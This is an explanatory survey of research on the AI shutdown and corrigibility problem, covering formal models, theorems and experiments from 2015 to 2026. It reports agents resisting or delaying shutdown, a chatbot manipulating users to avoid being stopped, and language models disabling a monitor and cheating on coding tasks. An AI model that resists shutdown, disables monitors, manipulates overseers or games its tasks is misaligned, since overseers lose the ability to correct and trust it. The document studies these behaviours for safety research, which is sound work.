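In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) turned the problem into a test. An agent in a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its direct route goes through a corridor with a tile that, half the time, holds it in place until the run ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the tile.

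An interrupted run scores −100, and a successful one scores less than 50. Going straight for the goal averages less than −25, so an agent that maximises its score should make the detour to the button. Leike and colleagues also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, that counted only the runs without an interruption, and the extra steps of the detour lowered it.

They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of what it actually does, learned to press the button. As the 2016 theory predicted, Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not. But this result required a small change to the program, so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption had forced instead of the one it had proposed. The first and last rows of the warehouse table differ in the same way.

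Leike and colleagues described such grids as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that fails them is unlikely to be safe in a harder setting, but passing doesn't show that it would be. They also warned that their performance score was an imperfect version of the 2016 definition and could fail if the agent knew in advance whether it would be interrupted.

### Agents that understand the button

Orseau and Armstrong did consider an agent that plans, an ideal design by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. The agent goes through a list of possible worlds, follows the best plan for the first one that fits everything it has observed, and sometimes explores at random. They proved that, with minor changes, it meets the weaker version of their definition in every computable world without chance events. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent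 agent would resist being shut down.

The proof works because the interruption scheme is part of the agent, not part of any of the worlds on its list. When this agent plans, it assumes it will carry out its plan. An agent whose model of the world included its own program and the operator's remote control would predict the forced stops. It could then work out that outdoor trips earn 0.5 on average but would earn 1 if it jammed the remote control. Hudson likewise objects that the 2016 approach works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals.

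Disregarding interruptions can also be the wrong behaviour. If people switch a robot off every night at 2 a.m., they want it to accept this but also to put down anything fragile first. Orseau and Armstrong thought such scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) described their topic as one subproblem of corrigibility, from the standpoint of machine learning.

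### Holtman's planner

In 2019, Holtman instead studied an agent that does no learning. The agent, in a simulated car factory, predicts perfectly because it runs a copy of the simulator. His model puts everything in one world, including the agent's reward function, any machines it builds, and the people who may press the button. The agent can therefore foresee that a press will change its goal.

Without a safety layer, the agent used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the pressing of its stop button. When one act of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 time steps or more, the press never came during the factory's 25 steps. Holtman's layer, which computes the balancing correction at the moment of the press, removes the incentive to delay it.

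Holtman proved that this agent meets the five requirements of 2015 and found that it has an incentive to protect the main parts of its safety layer. In the factory example, one possible reason is that a replacement without the layer would make fewer cars so that it could lobby to delay the press. The original agent gains nothing from a delay, so it would count those cars as a loss.

Holtman couldn't guarantee that the agent would fail gracefully in worlds where some force can break the layer, and he listed this as an open problem. He also warned that people might not survive the discovery of a loophole in the agent's original goal, so a corrigible agent still needs the safest goal its designers can write.

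### What indifferent agents leave undone

An agent could pass Holtman's requirements and still let its overseers make bad decisions. *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, addresses this by including the person in the definition. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user does. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

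- Obedience: whenever the person requests a shutdown, the agent and everything it has set running shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person requests a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would be better off with one.
- Caution: on average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than a neutral baseline.

The caution condition rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent with all three properties benefits the person on average. It may still manipulate them in other ways, for example by persuading them to give it more computing power while it cures cancer.

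They then tested earlier designs against this definition, including the indifference methods of Armstrong and of Soares and colleagues. Besides the known flaw with subagents, they noted that an indifferent agent has no incentive to make sure it receives the right instruction or to maintain equipment used only during a shutdown.

Jessica Taylor's rule, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, does better. It scores each plan twice, once with the button set to "unpressed" and once with it set to "pressed", and adds the scores. The agent can't raise its total by influencing the press, because the rule fixes the button in both cases. In the 2015 example of the construction machines, building in a safe halt scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, and leaving it out scores 10 − 1,000 = −990. The agent therefore builds in the halt, and it needs no compensation that could cancel the loss of 1,000.

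However, neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the person brings the agent slightly more reward for its ordinary task. The manipulation also sometimes stops the person from asking for a shutdown they want, and they lose 4 points each time. Indifference removes only the motive to manipulate for the sake of the button, so both kinds of agent still manipulate for the task reward. The person ends up with −0.25 points on average, when an immediate shutdown would have given them 0.

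Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions. It is sound, but vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledged that designers who could write that down would have much less need for a button. They hoped that existing methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, could approximate the conditions.

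### The corrigibility transformation

Researchers dropped the 2016 definition but kept its aim, an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Holtman's work and that of Carey and Everitt did not need a condition on how an agent behaves after endless learning. Hudson brought the aim back to machine learning with the corrigibility transformation, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The transformation applies to almost any goal and allows the agent to know about its button.

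The agent may refuse any request. Its reward for each action is what it would get under the original goal if it refused, plus a bonus for accepting. A second part of the agent, called a critic, predicts what it would get under the original goal if it refused.

Suppose a target is worth 32 points and loses 5% of its value with every step. The direct route takes 6 steps and has a 90% chance of a shutdown request, while a detour to a button that blocks requests takes 10 steps in all. With a bonus of 8, the values are:

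| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 19.2 | 27.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.4 | 31.5 |

The choice that scores worst under the original goal scores best under the new one.

Hudson proved that no other corrigible goal does better by the standards of the original one. Hudson calls a goal "interruptible" if it is unaffected by the possibility of someone cutting an action short, and proved that when the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only goals that don't depend on outcomes are interruptible. The transformed goal qualifies because the agent receives its reward for choosing an action, before carrying it out, so outcomes affect the reward only through the critic's prediction.

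Hudson adds a penalty for creating successor agents that would resist correction. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. This assumes that designers can list the actions that create such successors, but Hudson didn't try to define those actions in general.

In a version of the 2017 grid with a 90% chance of a shutdown request, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum. Agents trained with four other methods did so in less than 10% of runs. One of those methods forced the agent to accept every authorised request, but the agent pressed the button that blocks those requests in 62.5% of runs.

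Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment shows that these models can follow a written description of such a goal. Whether training would instil it more reliably has not been tested.

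## Why did MIRI come to see shutdown as being in conflict with rational choice?

Every formula that MIRI's researchers tried for an agent that accepts shutdown failed, and they thought they saw a general reason. They argued that an agent that never throws away value must act as an expected-utility maximiser, and that almost any expected-utility maximiser has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Since 2023 critics have mostly attacked the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid throwing away value.

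### From "wide-open" to "tried and failed"

In 2014 MIRI called the problem "wide-open". Yudkowsky (2016) still described it as a research task in *Shutdown problem*, an Arbital page dated 28 March. He split the task into finding a utility function that really means suspending safely to disk, and building an agent that switches to this function when a person presses the button but doesn't want to cause or prevent the press.

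On another Arbital page, he suggested that corrigibility might have a simple core. A corrigible AI would think of itself roughly as its programmers do, as an unfinished system that probably contains mistakes. Nobody had expressed this mathematically, but he treated the core as something researchers might find.

By late 2021 Yudkowsky was calling corrigibility "anti-natural". In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 23 he wrote that MIRI "tried and failed to find a coherent formula" for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. He added that many of the arguments against accepting correction may occur only to very intelligent systems. If so, good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones.

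MIRI hadn't tried every approach by then. Its researcher Evan Hubinger was still working on myopia, the idea of building a system that cares only about the very near future and so has little reason to protect itself from being shut down later.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of its online supplement, says that a smart AI would "not by default" let its developers change its goals if it could prevent them. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an earlier draft of the supplement traced MIRI's confidence to the technical intuitions its researchers had gained from their attempts.

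Outsiders can't easily assess those intuitions. Repeated failure is some evidence that a problem is hard, but the attempts in the 2015 paper all began with an agent that maximises expected utility. Their failure is only weak evidence about other kinds of agents unless capable agents have to be maximisers, which the general argument is supposed to establish.

### The argument from avoiding losses

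The argument has three steps:

1. A capable agent doesn't accept sure losses, meaning results that are worse by its own standards than others it could certainly have had.
2. An agent that never accepts sure losses acts as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. An expected-utility maximiser cares whether its button is pressed, and so has a reason to prevent or cause the press.

The claim about capable agents is the least disputed. An agent that notices it is wasting resources has a reason to change its behavior. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and agents that waste less may be more successful.

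Whether a utility maximiser resists shutdown depends on what its utility function is about. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground maximises a function that gives the top score to exactly those twitches. An agent that accepts shutdown could be a maximiser in the same way, so calling an agent a maximiser would not help predict how it responds to a stop button. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker claim, that an agent that cares about something in the world has an incentive to become more consistent in pursuing it. When such an agent adjusts itself, it judges its choices by what it cares about, not by whether an observer could invent a goal that fits them.

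Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't use the axioms of expected utility. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, another page of the supplement, they point out that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles. A programmer's guardrail is an obstacle whenever it makes a goal harder to reach, so they expect the thinking that produces a clever invention to find ways past it too. This account of problem-solving is plausible, but it isn't a proof. It leaves open whether designers could build an agent that searches widely for solutions but isn't inclined to get past the guardrail.

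### Turner's three rooms

When Yudkowsky called corrigibility anti-natural, he meant that it is very hard to write down a consistent utility function for an agent that lets others switch it off and doesn't manipulate them into doing so. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, looked for a formal analysis of this claim, found none, and wrote one in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021). ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.)

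Turner's agent moves among three places for ten time steps and receives a reward that depends only on where it ends up. Suppose it starts in a hall worth 1 and can move to a library worth 4 or a workshop worth 9. At the first step, people will correct the agent so that it goes to the library, unless it disables the correction. It gets 4 if it accepts the correction, but if it disables the correction, it can walk to the workshop and get 9.

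The agent has a reason to disable the correction unless the library is its best room. If the rewards are random, the library has a one in three chance of being best, or one in a hundred if there are a hundred rooms. Even when the library is best, the agent isn't reliably corrigible, because it would get the same reward by disabling the correction and walking to the library. Turner calls an agent "weakly corrigible" if some best plan accepts the correction and "strictly corrigible" if every best plan does. When the reward depends only on the room, strict corrigibility is impossible. Weak corrigibility towards all three rooms is possible only if all three are worth the same, and then the agent has no goal.

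Designers might add a bonus of 10 for ending up corrected. The rooms are then worth 11, 14 and 19 if the agent is corrected, and it can get at most 9 by disabling the correction, so it accepts every correction. But if people are happy with the agent and plan to leave it alone, it can get 9 in the workshop or at least 11 by tricking them into correcting it, so it tricks them. The agent ranks the final results in the same order whatever people intend, but corrigibility requires it to prefer correction only when people want to correct it.

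Turner also assumed that the correction people choose doesn't depend on what the agent does. He warned that without this assumption, an agent might manipulate people into choosing whichever correction best serves its original goal.

Readers of the post found two ways around the result. One adapted Holtman's balancing term, which gives the agent the same expected utility whether or not it is corrected. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the correction or by tricking people into correcting it. Turner replied that it loses nothing by tricking them either, so manipulation remains one of its best plans.

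The other reader pointed out that the proof covers only rewards for the final state. A utility function that scores the whole history can penalise the act of disabling the correction. Turner called this kind of fix a "hacky prohibition". The reader answered that corrigibility may need one, since people care about both an agent's results and how it gets them. Soares and colleagues had rejected such penalties in 2015.

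Turner's partial solution was his method called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to reach other goals, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If doing nothing would lead to correction, then avoiding correction is a large change and brings a large penalty. The penalty depends on what people were going to do, which a fixed ranking of results can't take into account. Turner didn't claim that this solved the problem.

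In May 2023 he added a note that his post was "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought he had confused reward with utility. In training, reward mostly serves to adjust a neural network, and the resulting network need not have reward as its goal or behave optimally.

### Can anyone exploit a preferential gap?

The usual argument that agents that avoid losses are expected-utility maximisers relies on money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent with a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry and strawberry to vanilla, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. After three swaps it has its original flavour and three pennies less. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to defend the axioms of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality.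 He considers the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but offers only a weaker one for continuity.

The money-pump argument for completeness applies to agents with preferential gaps. Let A be a well-paid military career, A-minus the same career at a slightly lower salary, and B the priesthood. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

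1. The agent has A, and someone offers it B. It has no preference between them, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers it A-minus for B. It has no preference here either, so it may accept again.

The agent now has A-minus when it could have kept A. An indifferent agent avoids this because it values B exactly as much as A, so it prefers B to A-minus and refuses the second trade.

The agent with circular preferences loses because it prefers each swap, whereas the agent with a gap is only free to make each trade and loses only if it happens to make both. The second pump is therefore an argument against gaps only if one can show that nothing would stop the agent from making both trades.

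Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that a simple rule would keep an agent from trading A for B and then B for A-minus, which it likes less than A. Under this rule, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it trades A for B, it has turned down A, so it refuses A-minus and keeps B. The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, because it has none between B and A-minus.

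Thornley's title refers to a broader point. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents that obey its axioms, and doesn't show that agents that violate them will suffer losses. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they aren't theorems and they rest on further assumptions. The money-pump argument for completeness assumes that an agent's choices depend only on the options ahead of it, not on those it has passed up. Thornley thinks this assumption is probably false of advanced artificial agents, since designers can build agents that remember the options they passed up.

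He also noticed that philosophers use these arguments to conclude that agents are rationally required to obey an axiom, while people in AI safety use them to conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* obey it. The first conclusion could be true and the second false if engineers can train an agent that stays irrational in a harmless way.

One objection is that the rule merely changes the agent's preferences, since an agent that always keeps B when offered A-minus seems to prefer B to A-minus. But it keeps B only because it once gave up A. Without that history, it may take either B or A-minus, and it may still take either when choosing between A and B. An agent with a real preference would also be willing to give something up to satisfy it. That kind of preference matters for the shutdown problem because the danger is an agent that gives something up to influence the button.

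Defenders of the coherence argument can also redescribe what the agent cares about. If its preferences are about entire histories of trades, including the offers it refused, then some utility function may fit its behaviour. They can defend the agent that pays to go round the circle of ice-cream flavours in the same way, by supposing that it likes going round in circles. Avoiding losses then does imply maximising utility, but only trivially, and this gives no reason to think that the maximiser cares about its button.

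### Would the agent close its own gaps?

A stronger reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses but would do better without the gaps. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, had believed that markets and other systems with incomplete preferences are perfectly stable, until Soares persuaded him otherwise. Wentworth and David Lorell made this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after Thornley had entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences for the shutdown problem.

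They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a complete set of preferences and a veto. Their committee is two people, John and David, sharing a pizza:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each, so their committee has a gap in its preferences between anchovy and the other two. When someone offers to replace the current pizza with another kind, either of them can refuse. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can be stuck with mushroom even when they could have reached pepperoni by switching to anchovy first.

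Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract that both people sign before the offers begin. With some probability John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability David gives up his veto on going from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy comes up exactly as often as before. The only net effect is to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. For example, the contract might have these results:

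| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Contract | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Both people gain 0.1, so both sign. While the committee has a gap of this kind, another contract can bring a further gain, and the process stops only when the committee's preferences amount to a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to remove them, and that designers who rely on gaps for safety have to find a way around that incentive.

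Wentworth and Lorell presented the argument as an intuitive sketch and listed its weaknesses. The committee members have to agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no contract that appeals to both. The members also ignore the future whenever they consider a trade, although they plan ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell thought the setup could still describe a system whose designer or training shapes its preferences in advance.

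Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents* that they had considered only one rule for choosing, the veto rule, under which the agent refuses any option that a member of the committee ranks below what it has. He agreed that this rule leads to losses. In his example, the agent has A and can swap it for B, and anyone who accepts B can later swap it for A-plus, an improved version of A. The results of three rules are:

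| Rule | A, then B, then A-minus | A, then B, then A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: trade only for something preferred | A | A, though A-plus was available |
| Memory: never take anything worse than an option already turned down | A or B | A, B or A-plus |
| Foresight: rule out any plan whose result is worse than another plan's | A or B | B or A-plus |

Only an agent that looks ahead is safe in both cases. Such an agent gains nothing from the contract, because it already avoids the result the contract was meant to prevent. The argument that gaps are unstable therefore applies to agents that don't plan, which are not the agents MIRI worries about.

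A weaker form of the argument survives this. For any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, engineers could build a similar one with complete preferences and no special rule for choosing, and that agent might be simpler. If training favours simple designs, it may produce agents without gaps even though agents with them would do no worse. Theorems about rational choice can't settle whether training does this. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) surveys tests on language models, some of which point this way. In one, later generations of models departed less from rational choice, and in another, larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility. But nobody in these tests was trying to train a model to keep a gap.

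### Petersen's proof

Sami Petersen turned the idea behind Thornley's rule into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (August 2023). Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans still open to it and discards any that it likes less than another. It may follow any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than one of its alternatives at an earlier stage.

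An agent is "invulnerable", in Petersen's sense, if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss and it also never accepts a loss, or passes up a sure gain, when its preferences merely allow this. The second condition is the demanding one, because it covers the pump against gaps. Petersen proved that the rule makes an agent invulnerable under each of the main theories of how to choose over time:

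- An agent that plans afresh at each choice is invulnerable if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent will do after it.
- An agent that predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them is invulnerable even without that restriction.
- An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is invulnerable almost by definition.

The proofs assume only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility, and the argument as MIRI's side had usually stated it fails at that step.

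Petersen also asked whether an agent that follows the rule for long enough would end up behaving as though its preferences were complete, an effect he called trammelling. He argued that it wouldn't if it knew all the choices ahead. He compared it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water and picks the hay at random. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay all along.

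Some trammelling can occur when the agent meets choices it hadn't imagined. If it can rank options within groups but not between them, at least as many options stay open to an arbitrary choice as there are groups. With five sizes of hay bale and five sizes of bucket, for example, the agent can learn to ignore the smaller ones, but it never acquires a preference between the largest bale and the largest bucket. Petersen proved this only for cases without chance events, and he acknowledged that his answer for known choices was a conceptual argument, not a formal result.

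A critic who worked through the proofs objected that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent first picks one of several acceptable plans, and from then on it acts like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. With a stop button, the agent could pick at random between a plan in which people press it and one in which they don't, then work to make its plan succeed, against the operators if necessary. Petersen answered that the set of plans acceptable at the start still matters, because it reveals where the agent has no preference.

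Invulnerability to exploitation doesn't make an agent safe to switch off, because a rule that forbids losses still allows a plan that prevents a button press without incurring one. Petersen showed that a capable agent can have preferential gaps, but designers would still have to choose gaps that keep it from interfering with the button. Thornley later proposed designs with incomplete preferences that aim to do this.

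### Christiano's basin

In MIRI's argument, capable agents lose corrigibility unless a designer finds an exact formula for it. Christiano argued nearly the opposite in his 2017 essay on corrigibility, claiming that an agent will tend to become more corrigible if it is corrigible enough to begin with. He described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes.

Suppose an AI tries to do what its overseer would want, but is slightly wrong about what that is. The overseer wants, among other things, to stay informed, remain in control and find out about mistakes. The AI can get this right even if it is wrong about much else, so it helps the overseer find its errors, and each correction makes it better at helping. An agent with a slightly wrong fixed goal protects the error instead. On Christiano's view, designers have to start the AI somewhere inside the basin, rather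 than hit a narrow target, and avoid anything that would push it out.

MIRI's main reason is the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI expects to stop needing people's advice as it learns. A comment on the forum post *Simplifying Corrigibility* uses this problem to explain the word "anti-natural". On this view, an agent that expects to know best but still plans to do something other than what it thinks best is strange to build and hard to keep stable.

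Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "corrigibility". Christiano means a general disposition to help people stay in control, which an AI might learn from examples. Yudkowsky means a way of reasoning that keeps an AI open to correction even when it would otherwise conclude that the correction is a mistake. An AI might have the first without the second. The two sides also disagree about how training generalises. People can train a system only on cases they can judge, and MIRI doubts that what the system learns from those cases will hold in plans that nobody can follow.

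The theorems behind MIRI's position are narrower than its conclusion. Soares and colleagues proved that particular ways of combining two utility functions fail, and Turner proved that a reward for final results fails in one small environment. The claims that capable agents must become maximisers, or that skill at solving problems brings resistance to correction, remain assertions. Christiano's essay has no theorem, model or experiment. The off-switch game is evidence that an agent can maximise utility and still accept correction, but only while it is unsure what people want.

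Christiano also didn't measure how wide the basin is or give a test for whether a system has started inside it. Carey's robot with the sign error started outside it, and further contact with its overseer didn't make it more corrigible.

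## What did philosophers change when they took up the problem in 2023?

MIRI's researchers had looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept its stop button. The philosopher Thornley instead listed rules of choice that each look harmless. He proved that an agent that follows them all will interfere with its button whenever it cares whether the button is pressed and can interfere without giving anything up. He also argued that any agent useful enough to be worth building will usually care, and will often give something up to interfere. To prevent this, a designer has to decide which rule the agent should break.

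### The contest

The problem reached philosophers partly through a contest. In late 2022 AI Alignment Awards, a project funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, invited essays of up to 500 words on two problems. The first was how to make sure that powerful AI systems let people turn them off, with the 2015 corrigibility paper as the starting point. The second was goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The organisers offered up to $100,000, though they expected most prizes to be far smaller, and said the contest was mainly for newcomers to AI safety.

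Some readers of the announcement were sceptical. One commenter thought the panel would look weird to machine-learning researchers, because its four judges seemed to have one first-author paper at a top conference between them. Holtman thought that organisers who ask for 500 words are running an essay contest, not a research contest. He thought the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved, and cited papers with mathematical proofs, including some of his own. He wanted essays on how to make companies use such methods even when that hurts their profits.

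In July 2023 AI Alignment Awards announced that it had received 118 entries and chosen seven for its main prizes.

| Contest | Winner | Prize | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Two theorems about which agents interfere with a button, and a design meant to avoid them |
| Shutdown | Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive conditions on an agent conflict |
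| Shutdown | Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 | Tests of language models that other language models write |
| Shutdown | Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | An agent that gains better information by shutting down |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | A framework for systems that learn a correlate of the intended goal |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Simplified circuits that explain why an agent scores well |
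| Goal misgeneralisation | Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Predicting people's preferences from the way their values depend on one another |

Nelson's agent resembles the uncertain robot in the off-switch game. It accepts shutdown because it expects people to correct its beliefs while it is off and then put it back to work. If it is certain of its reward function, it has no beliefs about its goal to correct, so it loses most of its reason to accept shutdown. Perez and colleagues found that training language models on human feedback made them express a greater desire to avoid shutdown.

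Soares, first author of the 2015 paper, was one of the judges. He called Thornley's entry a great start but wanted it to be shorter and to explore more deeply what happens when an agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Prizes are still part of the field. *announcing the corrigibility research fund* (2026) describes a fund that offers more than $100,000 for corrigibility research done in 2026. Researchers don't have to apply, because the fund looks for good work after it appears.

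### Snyder's circle

Snyder's entry is a compact example of a method that Thornley also uses, which is to write down conditions on an agent's preferences and prove what follows from them. Snyder considers an agent that is supposed to pursue a utility function, U, without caring about some event, such as its own shutdown. The entry, as AI Alignment Awards summarises it, has two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
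- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected U than another given a shutdown, and also a higher expected U given no shutdown, the agent prefers it. An agent that meets this condition won't give up utility just to change the odds of a shutdown.

Snyder proved that no agent can always meet both without having circular preferences. The proof uses a choice between four actions, and these numbers produce such a circle:

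| Action | Chance of shutdown | U if shut down | U if not | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under sane pure bets, the agent prefers A to B and C to D, because the options in each pair have the same chance of shutdown but A and C have higher averages. Under weak indifference, it prefers B to C and D to A, because B and D do better in both columns of outcomes. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

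Every design has to give up one of the conditions. An ordinary maximiser ranks options by their averages, so it prefers C to B and has a reason to influence the shutdown. The corrected agent of 2015 considers only the "if not" column, so it prefers B to A, even though A is better on average and the shutdown is equally likely in both. It ignores what happens after a shutdown, which is also why it built construction machines that nobody could stop. Soares thought Snyder's result would help researchers analyse new proposals, since they could ask which condition each one breaks and how its designer justifies that.

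### From the contest to a philosophy journal

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, brought in philosophers through a fellowship for doctoral students, postdocs and professors. When it introduced the fellows' drafts, CAIS argued that conceptual work on AI safety involves vague problems that are hard to define, and that philosophers specialise in such problems. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists a $1,433,000 grant that funded the fellowship, a workshop, and prizes at a machine-learning conference.

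Thornley was one of the fellows. The University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* page lists a doctorate there from 2019 to 2022 and a research post from 2023 at the Global Priorities Institute, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Most of the articles it lists are on population ethics (how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people).

In October 2023 CAIS announced Thornley's draft under the title *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*. The draft added a theorem to the two in the contest entry and left the proposed design for separate work. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper in April 2024 and published it in June with a new subtitle, *An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists*. Thornley thanked Soares, Wentworth and Carey, among others, for comments, so the philosophical work was connected to the earlier research from the start.

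### Constructive decision theory

Thornley calls the shutdown problem more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but he thinks decision theorists should work on it anyway. They usually divide their subject into a descriptive branch, about how actual agents behave, and a normative branch, about how rational agents behave. Thornley describes a lesser-known third branch, constructive decision theory, which asks how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way.

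Someone might have no preference between the army and the priesthood, even after a small rise in army pay. A descriptive theorist asks whether people really have such preference gaps, and a normative theorist asks whether the gaps are irrational. A constructive theorist asks whether we would want a robot to have a gap like this, and whether engineers could train it to have one. The dispute over coherence arguments still matters to the constructive question, but mainly because it bears on whether an agent with gaps could be capable and stable.

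Thornley thinks that earlier work, including the 2015 papers, the off-switch game and safe interruptibility, belongs to this branch. He expects a solution to the shutdown problem to have three parts: conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that an agent meeting them lets people shut it down, and a way to train agents to meet them. Philosophers have experience with conditions and proofs, and could work with machine-learning engineers on the training.

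Thornley also gives a reason to want a button even if alignment goes well. Engineers might build agents that serve what people want today, but people might later want something else. A working button would let people shut down the old agents and build new ones. He assumes throughout that people all want the same things, which he admits is false, so he leaves open who should control the button when they disagree.

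### Leave, Prevent and Cause

In Thornley's model, time moves in steps and the agent chooses an action at each one. A trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions. An action can lead to several trajectories, and Thornley calls the agent's probabilities over them a lottery. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The agent's training is over, so the model contains no reward signal. The only link between preferences and behaviour is that the agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one.

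His first theorem concerns a moment at which the agent can influence its button. It has three options:

- Leave: it doesn't touch the button, and people press it with probability g.
- Prevent: it tries to stop a press, which lowers the probability to f.
- Cause: it tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to h.

Prevent and Cause are attempts that may fail, so the chance of a press can be above 0 after Prevent (f) and below 1 after Cause (h). If people press the button, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it carries on. For now, Thornley assumes that the choice affects only the chance of a press, so the agent gives up nothing by making an attempt.

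Suppose f is 10%, g is 50% and h is 90%:

| Action | Chance that the agent shuts down | Chance that it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 90% |
| Leave | 50% | 50% |
| Cause | 90% | 10% |

### The first theorem: preferences about the button lead to interference

Thornley proves that if an agent meets six conditions, it reliably chooses Prevent when it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and reliably chooses Cause when it prefers shutting down. The conditions are:

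- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences chain together, as the axiom of expected utility theory requires.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it will choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges its actions by these predictions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button. It may still care whether anyone presses the button.
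- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and a correspondingly lower chance of Y, to a lower chance of X.

The proof for an agent that prefers carrying on goes roughly as follows:

1. By Backward Induction, the agent sees each action as a lottery between shutting down and carrying on, with the odds in the table.
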